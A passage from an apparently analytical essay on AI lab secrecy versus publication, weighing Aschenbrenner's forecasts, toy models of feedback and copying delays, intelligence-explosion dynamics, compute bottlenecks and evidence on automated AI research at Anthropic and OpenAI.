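Kannegieter's argument about policy doesn't depend on those scores. He pointed out that even a ten-year delay would change what governments ought to do, because it would give them a decade to work on safety and build trust with other countries. Measures that look necessary in a three-year emergency, such as nationalising labs or shutting out foreign researchers, could then hold back the research that makes AI safer. He also warned that leaders who believe in an existential race can rationalise almost anything, as in the red scares of the Cold War. Aschenbrenner could reply that waiting is dangerous too, because security takes years to build. Since nobody knows the date, that is a good reason to start securing data centres early, but it is a weaker reason to stop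 publishing early, because a lab can do that in a day (though it can't take back what it has already published).

### What has happened to his predictions

| Prediction | His date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key methods leak to China | June 2025 to June 2026 | Period over; the public evidence does not settle it |
| AGI | About 2027 | Open |
| A government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Open |
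| Intelligence explosion under way | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| Superintelligence | 2030 | Open |

Two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have tried to grade the essays as a whole. Jamie Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, used Anthropic's Claude to check the predictions and Google's Gemini to criticise the results. By this count, investment and the efficiency of methods were growing faster than Aschenbrenner had forecast, while revenue and the government's response were behind his forecast. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, judged three predictions to be on track and one clearly wrong, with the others open or too early to grade. Edison built on Harris's post and also used AI to write, so the two checks are not independent.

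Edison and Harris both think Aschenbrenner was wrong about open models, and this matters more to the case for lock-down than anything he got right. He expected secrecy to put a few American labs far ahead, with open models a couple of years behind. Edison and DeepSeek itself estimate that by 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only about three to six months behind. Harris adds that Aschenbrenner failed to foresee how much Chinese labs would innovate on their own. Aschenbrenner had listed reinforcement learning among the likely breakthroughs, and in January 2025, seven months after his essays came out, DeepSeek published a description of how it had used the technique to train R1.

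Leaked American secrets could explain the small gap, but so could skilled Chinese researchers or the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If leaks explain it, lock-down is overdue. Vetting staff and sealing off computers would not have widened the gap much if the other two explanations are closer to the truth. The public record of espionage doesn't settle the matter. A former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, was found guilty in January 2026 of stealing the company's secrets, but he took the files in 2022 and 2023, before Aschenbrenner made his prediction. Successful spies also tend to leave no public record, and one commenter on Harris's post doubted that good evidence would have appeared by now.

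Other commenters denied that China was racing at all. One observed that Chinese spending on AI was tiny compared with American spending, and that the Chinese government had discouraged its companies from importing Nvidia's chips. Aschenbrenner had allowed for a slow start, writing in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and that American labs therefore had time to improve their security before the serious spying began. But the longer China goes without an all-out effort, the less reason there is to plan as though one were certain.

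### Later versions of the argument

By the end of 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. For Gladstone AI's report, which followed in April 2025, Harris and Harris interviewed over 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They accepted most of Aschenbrenner's argument, but not his view that the United States had a lead it might lose. They thought it would have no lead until it secured the labs, because China was almost certainly inside all of them already. American agencies do not spy on American companies, so China might learn of a breakthrough before the American government did. Readers have to take much of this on trust, since many of the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the text.

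Harris and Harris also warned that data centres depend on Chinese components that could hide surveillance devices, and that a rival that had stolen a lab's work could then sabotage the lab and build superintelligence first. A lab that only stopped publishing and vetted its staff would still face both risks. They wanted a secure data centre designed from the ground up, an intelligence campaign to disrupt rival projects, and checks to prevent any one person or group from controlling the result. They did not treat the problem as simply a race, because they took seriously the possibility that nobody can control superintelligence. They said that whether anyone can should shape the whole strategy.

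In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also wanted labs to protect their weights, mainly to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors. But they argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. They expected other states to threaten or sabotage such a project before it produced a weapon that could dominate them, and they hoped the threat of sabotage would deter every country from seeking such dominance.

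## How the time left changes what openness gains and costs

A short race leaves a publisher little time to benefit from feedback and a rival little time to use what it has read. Less time therefore strengthens the case for secrecy only if the rival can use the work sooner than the publisher can benefit from it. Aschenbrenner's case for lock-down depends on this premise, though he never states it.

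### An illustration with two delays

A simple model illustrates the premise. Its numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. As in the earlier example, openness adds *a* to the leader's progress each year and *b* to the rival's, measured here in orders of magnitude of computing power. *T* is the number of years until the size of the lead decides the outcome. The feedback delay is *f*, and the copying delay, *c*, is how long the rival takes to put published work to use.

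Openness then gives the leader *a* × (*T* − *f*) and the rival *b* × (*T* − *c*). A negative amount counts as zero, because an improvement that arrives after the contest helps nobody. Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2, feedback takes two years and copying takes six months.

| Years left | Leader gains | Rival gains | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.9 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
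| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten years left, publishing widens the lead by as much as tripling the leader's computing power would. With two years left, it narrows the lead by as much as halving that computing power would, because by the end of that time the rival has benefited for eighteen months and the leader hasn't benefited at all. The break-even point, where both gain equally, is *T* = (*af* − *bc*)/(*a* − *b*), which here is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.1, or five years.

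Publication shrinks the lead most when the time left equals the feedback delay. In a shorter race, the rival also has less time to copy, and with six months left publication makes no difference. Someone who expects the race to end within months therefore has less reason to worry about papers than someone who expects it to end in two years. This reasoning doesn't apply to model weights, because a thief can run a stolen model almost at once.

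If *b* is at least as large as *a* and copying is faster than feedback, openness never widens the lead, however long the race lasts, because the rival starts to benefit first and gains at least as much each year.

The usual advice can even reverse. If we swap the two sides' numbers, the leader gains 0.2 a year starting after six months, and the rival gains 0.3 a year starting after two years. Openness then adds 0.3 to the lead in a two-year race but takes 0.5 from it in a ten-year race.

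The five-year break-even point is also sensitive to its assumptions. It rises to 23 years if the rival gains 0.28 a year instead of 0.2, and falls to two years if feedback takes one year instead of two. Halving both sides' gains would not change it, which is useful because the other side's assumed gain of 0.3 a year is probably far too high. It is more than half of the total yearly improvement in methods that RAND reports.

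### How quickly rivals copy

OpenAI published GPT-3, an early large language model, in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model seven months later, but the first successful replication of GPT-3, by Meta, took 23 months, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. The seven-month figure is a better estimate of how quickly a strong rival can catch up, since a rival needs an equally good model rather than a replica. But DeepMind might have built its model without OpenAI's paper, so the figure doesn't show how much the paper helped.

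Two other cases come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Their version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which the original scored about 90%. And after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. (The essay also passes on a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.)

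In both cases the copiers worked without a full description of the method. The academics knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, but DeepMind's paper came out on the same day as theirs. So the model's *b* should include only what publication adds to what a rival would work out anyway. If a rival needed four months with a paper and seven without it, publishing would shorten the leader's lead by three months.

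Hiding that something is possible may gain more time than hiding how it works. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. DeepSeek published R1 about four months after o1's release, but it may have started work before then, so the comparison is only suggestive. Shlegeris also guesses that a job inside a frontier lab would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His guess concerns information relevant to safety, and he hears a lot of gossip, presumably more than a lab in Beijing does.

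Copying a method takes time, however well it is described. Epoch AI points out that even a rival who understood a new method immediately would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. Chinese labs such as MiniMax also spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out what works. A copying delay of three months to a year seems reasonable for a well-equipped rival. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, which fits that range, although the lag reflects much besides copying.

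### How long feedback takes

The evidence on feedback is thinner. DeepSeek is a useful case because it says where it got many of its methods. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model uses Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training that other researchers described in 2024 and 2025. It also uses hyper-connections, a way of passing information between a model's layers that dates from 2025, which DeepSeek had to modify because the original version often made training unstable in models with many layers. The company's next model, described that September in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has a design inspired by YOCO, which dates from 2024.

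In these examples, one to two years passed between an outsider's paper and a finished model that used the idea. The full feedback delay is longer, because outsiders first have to read the lab's own work, build on it and publish the result.

Feedback therefore usually involves copying twice, first by outsiders and then by the publisher. If everyone copies at the same speed, feedback must take longer than copying, which is a better reason to accept Aschenbrenner's unstated premise than any of the measured cases. But corrections can arrive very quickly, as they did for OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, and a rival short of chips may understand a paper at once but be unable to use it for a year.

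Feedback from other sciences is slower still. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) examined the use of foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks, across half a million papers. In every field, researchers tended to use models at least three years old, and in physics the average age was six years. A lab would probably have to wait much longer to learn from physicists who use its models than from other AI researchers.

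The premise about delays is therefore probably true of frontier AI, but how long a race must be before openness widens the lead also depends on *a* and *b*, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI gives some reason to think the leader might gain more. Big labs follow the academic literature, and some innovations, including the transformer, save more computing power in larger training runs, so the lab with the most chips benefits most from them. But a follower has more to learn. Because both gains are so uncertain, the break-even point could be two years or twenty, or there might not be one.

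### Forecasts of the time left

No forecast gives *T* directly, because even afterwards no one could look up the date when a lead became decisive. The closest substitutes are forecasts of particular AI milestones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both forecasters had moved their dates earlier by more than a year in three months.

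In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers with AI now work at twice their unaided speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed, measured in multiples of unaided speed, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which would put the automated coder in spring 2028.

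The starting figure is a judgement that falls between two estimates. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave four times. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by only about a year. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues at that rate. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All three forecasters assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

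Such models can be very sensitive to their assumptions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warned in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The group's new method depends less on that parameter.

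Other experts expect AGI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, was 2047.

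Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute required a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A state could gain a large military advantage from a less capable system. The panel may also be too cautious. Its experts expected the best model to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured one at 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. *T* is probably shorter than the institute's dates suggest, but that doesn't make two or three years likely.

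### Choosing before anyone knows the date

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates rather than pick one. Even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, gave a wide 80% interval, from 2027 to some time after 2050, for an AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to a hundred years away.

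In the model, relying on a single date leads to bad decisions. Someone whose median estimate is five years would conclude that publishing makes no difference, although it could lead to a loss of 0.3 or a gain of 0.5. Averaging over all the possible dates is better but can still mislead. The loss never exceeds 0.3, while the gain grows by 0.1 with every extra year, so a small chance of a very long race can outweigh a large chance of a short one. But an advantage thirty years from now may be worth much less than the same advantage in a race that is about to be decided, and a lab can change its policy in the meantime.

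A secretive lab can start publishing whenever it likes, but if a lab switches from openness to secrecy, its rivals keep what they have already read. Suppose the race will last either two years or ten, and the lab finds out which after one year.

| First-year policy | Two-year race | Ten-year race | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, then stop if the race is short | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
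| Keep secret, then publish if the race is long | 0 | +0.4 | +0.20 |

The loss from a year of unnecessary secrecy is 0.1, and the loss from a year of publication the lab later regrets is 0.2, so it is better to start with secrecy if the chance of a two-year race is above one in three. If an advantage in the short race is worth twice as much as in the long one, the threshold falls to one in five. As Ord reads it, Kokotajlo's forecast put the chance of transformative AI arriving before the current American presidential term ends in January 2029 at 28%, between the two thresholds. Both thresholds depend on invented numbers, and other numbers would give different thresholds.

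Waiting also helps only if the lab learns how long the race will be. Ord thinks this uncertainty is very unlikely to clear until the events are upon us. If he's right, a lab that waits for clarity will stay closed for the whole ten years and gain nothing, whereas always publishing would average +0.1 at even odds. Temporary secrecy should therefore end on a set date unless someone can justify extending it.

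Situational Awareness called the coming loss of key methods to China irreversible. Every publication is irreversible in the sense that it can't be taken back, but much of what labs publish goes out of date quickly. The settings that worked for one model may be of little use two generations later, so a lab that regrets publishing them has not lost much. But the transformer is still in use nine years after Google published it. Caution makes most sense for ideas that last that long, but outsiders can also build the most on them.

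## What a fast takeoff does to a lead

The model with two delays assumed that each side keeps progressing at a steady rate. That may stop being true once AI systems do AI research, because better systems can then build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the process can also fizzle out if each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

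### How the feedback loop works

A lab's chips can run a certain number of AI systems that do research. If these systems improve the AI software, the same chips can run more of them, or cleverer ones, which then improve the software again. This loop could be fast because it needs no new hardware. A lab can put an improved model to work almost at once, while chip factories and data centres take years to build.

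Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

$$g = R^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

The growth rate of software, *g*, equals research input, *R*, to the power λ times the software level, *A*, to the power −β. A higher *A* means the software needs less computing power to reach a given capability. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the economists' name for this, "stepping on toes". The exponent β is above zero when discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

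While people do the research, a lab can raise *R* only by hiring staff or buying computers. Under full automation, *R* rises with *A*, because better software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power λ, while the growing difficulty of research divides it by 2 to the power β. Progress therefore accelerates when λ/β is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. For example, every fourfold improvement in software doubles the pace if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, but halves it if λ is 0.5 and β is 1.

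Researchers can estimate λ/β before any lab has automated its research. As long as software improves at a constant rate, the ratio equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of software progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, a lab would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback loop from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two papers are not independent.

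### Why six months can become a wide gap

A lab with a six-month lead is ahead by a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every two months. The follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level either way, but in a fast takeoff the leader gets much further in that time.

The table below applies the equation to two labs on the same path, six months apart. Software starts out doubling every year, and the figures show how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's. The outer columns use the values of λ and β from the example above.

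| Time since the leader automated its research | λ/β = 0.5 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2½ years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 2¾ years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 22 |

In the last column, software becomes infinitely good shortly before the end of the third year, which is impossible. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation leaves out the time each trip around the loop takes. Growth can only become infinite if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a new model still takes months, though Chan and colleagues note that labs can save time by repeatedly improving one they have already trained. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, which would be enough to widen the gap.

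But better software doesn't automatically mean more power. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow skills that computers can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. A lab might then improve its algorithms very quickly but still be slow at anything that depends on messy data from the outside world. Some improvements also have little room to grow. A program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. If the leader reaches a limit, the follower reaches it six months later, so a wide gap may last no longer than the original lead.

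### What a leak is worth

Suppose a published method makes software 1.4 times as efficient. The method saves a rival six months if efficiency would otherwise double every year, but only one month if it would double every two months. In a fast takeoff, any single method soon goes out of date.

Stealing a model would help a rival far more, because the model embodies all the methods that went into it. In the last column of the table, a thief could make up a factor of 5.3, or even 22, in a day. If the model can do research, stealing it would give a feedback loop to a rival that had none, as Aschenbrenner feared. The rival would still have to work out how to train a successor, but the stolen model could help. After that, the rival's lag would depend mostly on how old the stolen copy was and how many chips the rival had.

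A single method could have the same effect if it were the last thing a rival needed to automate its research. Such a method would matter far more than its measured efficiency gain, and the lab that published it might not realise this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that this need not happen at any particular level of capability. A lab that plans to stop publishing once progress visibly speeds up could therefore stop too late.

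### The objection from computing power

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need chips. According to Chan and colleagues, a large developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But with a fixed number of chips, those researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Epoch AI tried to quantify this with the "elasticity of substitution", which economists use to measure how easily companies can replace machines with workers. One study put it at 0.7 for American manufacturing. Below 1, extra workers eventually achieve almost nothing without extra machines. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates what this would mean for AI. If labour and computing power carry equal weight, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could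 improve software at most about six times as fast as today. Other estimates from the wider economy put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, mainly because AI labs have more ways to use their resources efficiently than a washing-machine factory does. Their researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and choose better ones. The manufacturing studies also measured the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as the best one. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can also run twice as many experiments on the same chips, at least if it keeps the models in them equally capable.

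A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. Davidson answers that the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips. Yet progress in methods hasn't slowed. This is a good answer, but the evidence comes from a period when labs were also hiring many more people and buying many more chips.

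In a research note he called rough, Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. He defined an explosion as an improvement equivalent to at least five orders of magnitude more computing power, in less than a year and without new hardware. Aschenbrenner forecast almost exactly this, so even a prominent critic of the computing objection thought the forecast was probably wrong.

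In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from AI labs instead of factories. Their 27 yearly observations, from 2014 to 2024, cover how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If labs responded by using much more of it per employee, the two can probably replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make computing power hardly a bottleneck.

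They then counted experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive as the models grew. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. An explosion would then require discoveries to get easier as software improves, and in that case human researchers could produce one without AI.

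The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was a third of training computing at every lab in every year. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it were constant, but if it varied, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

In an intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, a shortage of chips never stops progress altogether, but adding researchers helps less. By Whitfill and Wu's formula, λ/β must then exceed 2 rather than 1 if computing power accounts for half of research effort. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would be too low, unless they already allow for this.

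Later work has not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, since researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments but may learn little from them about the largest models. Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. It also cites evidence that pretraining methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Better methods may therefore be of limited use without bigger training runs, although labs may have found methods that work best on large models only because they expected to have more chips.

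### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without more staff or chips. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set λ/β at 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. From this ratio and Epoch AI's data on how capability rises with computing power, they calculated that progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

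They estimate the actual increase at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit to programmers from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which comes to 9% a point over those 16 points. Cunningham's team thinks the staff very probably overestimated the gain. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4% a point. The team concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

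But the threshold is uncertain too. If λ/β were 1.9, the highest estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the 9% gain that Anthropic's staff reported would just exceed it. That gain is also an average over a period in which the newest models probably helped more than the early ones. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called their calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

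AI agents working alone have been less impressive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and the models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and cites several observers who say that AI is only picking the low-hanging fruit. The contest was a hard test because people had already optimised the program heavily, but frontier labs also work on heavily optimised programs.

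Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Pachocki and Clark work for companies trying to automate AI research, so they have better information than outsiders and perhaps a reason to expect success.

Labs could clear up much of this. For example, nobody outside them knows what share of research spending goes on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish that figure, along with their spending on staff and experiments. Rivals would learn little from these numbers about how to build a better model, and publishing them would help everyone else judge whether a fast takeoff is coming.

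### What this means for publishing methods

In a slow takeoff, a six-month lead remains a factor of about 1.4 or less in capability. If publishing a method shortens that lead by a month, the loss is only about 6% in capability. The decision to publish then depends on the same gains and delays as in any long contest, and the speed of takeoff adds no reason for secrecy. A lab might still delay its most valuable papers by a few months.

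Even if limited computing power slowed a fast takeoff, a small lead could still become large. At the ceiling of six times today's pace, software that now doubles every year would double every two months until discoveries got too hard to find, so a six-month lead could become a factor of 8. Experimental results would also be scarce, so a published method would save a rival the computing power needed to discover it, and a paper on what failed might save nearly as much. This is a strong reason to withhold methods from a rival with good researchers but few chips. Such a rival would gain less from a stolen model because it couldn't run many copies.

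If no bottleneck slows the takeoff, model weights matter more than papers. Human outsiders need a year or two to turn an idea into useful feedback, so the leader gains almost nothing by publishing during a takeoff that lasts months. A rival may not gain much either, since most methods would be out of date within weeks. The exceptions are methods for automating research and the weights of any model that can do it, which could let a rival with only a modest number of chips start its own loop of AI improving AI. A lab would have to protect these before the takeoff began. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan's paper, suggests that governments require labs to do AI research in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no internet connection. Since secure data centres take years to build, governments would have to decide while the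 evidence was still as unclear as it is now.

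## Automated research and the value of outside scientists

Publishing may hurt a lab with little time left because outsiders' help would arrive too late. A lab may also stop needing that help. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, from figures Anthropic released, that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If such agents become as good at research as people, publishing might bring a lab little benefit even in a contest that lasts decades.

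### How automation could lower the return on publishing

Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers, and by publishing it gets as much useful help from outsiders as another 500 would give it. Outsiders then supply a third of its research effort. If the lab adds 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a person, the outsiders' share falls to 500 out of 31,500, or 1.6%. The AI researchers can read everything the others find as soon as they find it, so the lab gets many of the benefits of open science without publishing anything. (Anthropic's 30,000 agents are not 30,000 scientists. The number only gives an idea of the scale.)

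Outside work can still be valuable when it is a small share of all research. A published method helps a lab however many AI researchers it has, and loses value only if those researchers would soon have found it anyway. If the lab would have needed a year to find the method, the paper gives it the method a year early, or about five weeks early if AI researchers make the lab ten times as fast. The argument that automated research makes outside work less valuable therefore holds only if AI researchers would find what outsiders find. An idea they would have missed is worth as much to the lab as before.

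The case for secrecy also depends on whether the rival has automated its research. Secrecy is most attractive to a leader whose rival still relies on people, because the rival gains a year from the leader's paper while the leader gains five weeks from an outsider's. If both sides automate at about the same time, most papers become less valuable to both.

### What labs have taken from outsiders

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that academics already added little, but he conceded in Situational Awareness that the labs had published nearly everything, including the transformer, until a couple of years earlier. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, an outside method that Google had published. Even if academics contribute little, a lab may still gain a great deal from what other companies publish.

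Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which methods had made language model training more efficient. They started from an estimate that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much computing power each change saved. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

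The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM, the design it replaced, needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that the switch reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. They attributed another factor of 3.7 to the "Chinchilla" correction, which changed how developers divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text, and a factor of 2.6 to everything else they counted. The three factors multiply to nearly 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of that gain if every doubling counts equally.

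The transformer came from Google and the Chinchilla correction from DeepMind, which Google owns. That supports Aschenbrenner's view of academia. But Google and DeepMind published both, and their competitors used them. A lab cut off from other companies' papers in 2017 would have missed the transformer, the largest improvement of the decade, unless it had found the idea itself. Publishing can also hurt the leading lab, as it did when OpenAI used the transformer to get ahead of Google.

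These figures are rough. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), far fewer than a frontier model has, so the factor of 352 rests on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, and their analysis ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important for reasoning models. Their total is also lower than the original estimate by a factor of 6.5.

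If a few large ideas account for most progress, though, the value of a typical outside paper is a poor guide to the value of outside research as a whole. A lab could be right that 999 in 1,000 outside papers are useless to it and still lose badly by missing the other one. Outsiders with few chips may have trouble recognising their own important ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method can help small models only modestly, or even make them worse, and still help large ones. They estimate that someone who trained only very small models may have gained no more than a factor of about 20 from all the new methods.

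Labs have kept using one another's work since 2023, at least in China. DeepSeek's 2026 models rely on several methods developed elsewhere, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to reason with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had published in 2024. Nobody outside the leading American labs knows how much those labs use DeepSeek's work, because they no longer describe their methods in detail. Aschenbrenner was probably right that academics contribute little directly to frontier models, but wrong if he meant that labs don't need outside research at all.

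### How much research AI does now

Anthropic measures automation on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. (Reuters' account in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) AI led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it alone.

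Anthropic used its own models to rate itself, based on Slack messages and other internal records. The ratings may be right, but outsiders can't check them. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that the releases are patchy. Even if AI leads 26% of the work, it may account for less of the progress, because the tasks it leads may be the routine ones.

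On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June they had run for less time than people worked. But running time doesn't measure the quality of the research. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours required someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided what to work on.

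Both companies therefore have something like a huge staff of capable junior researchers. That is much less than the argument against publishing requires, but AI is improving quickly, and it could change the value of outside scientists before it can do all of the research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

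### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could take over a whole research project. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables of data can detect that new data differ from the data it was given before.

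For each question, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1.

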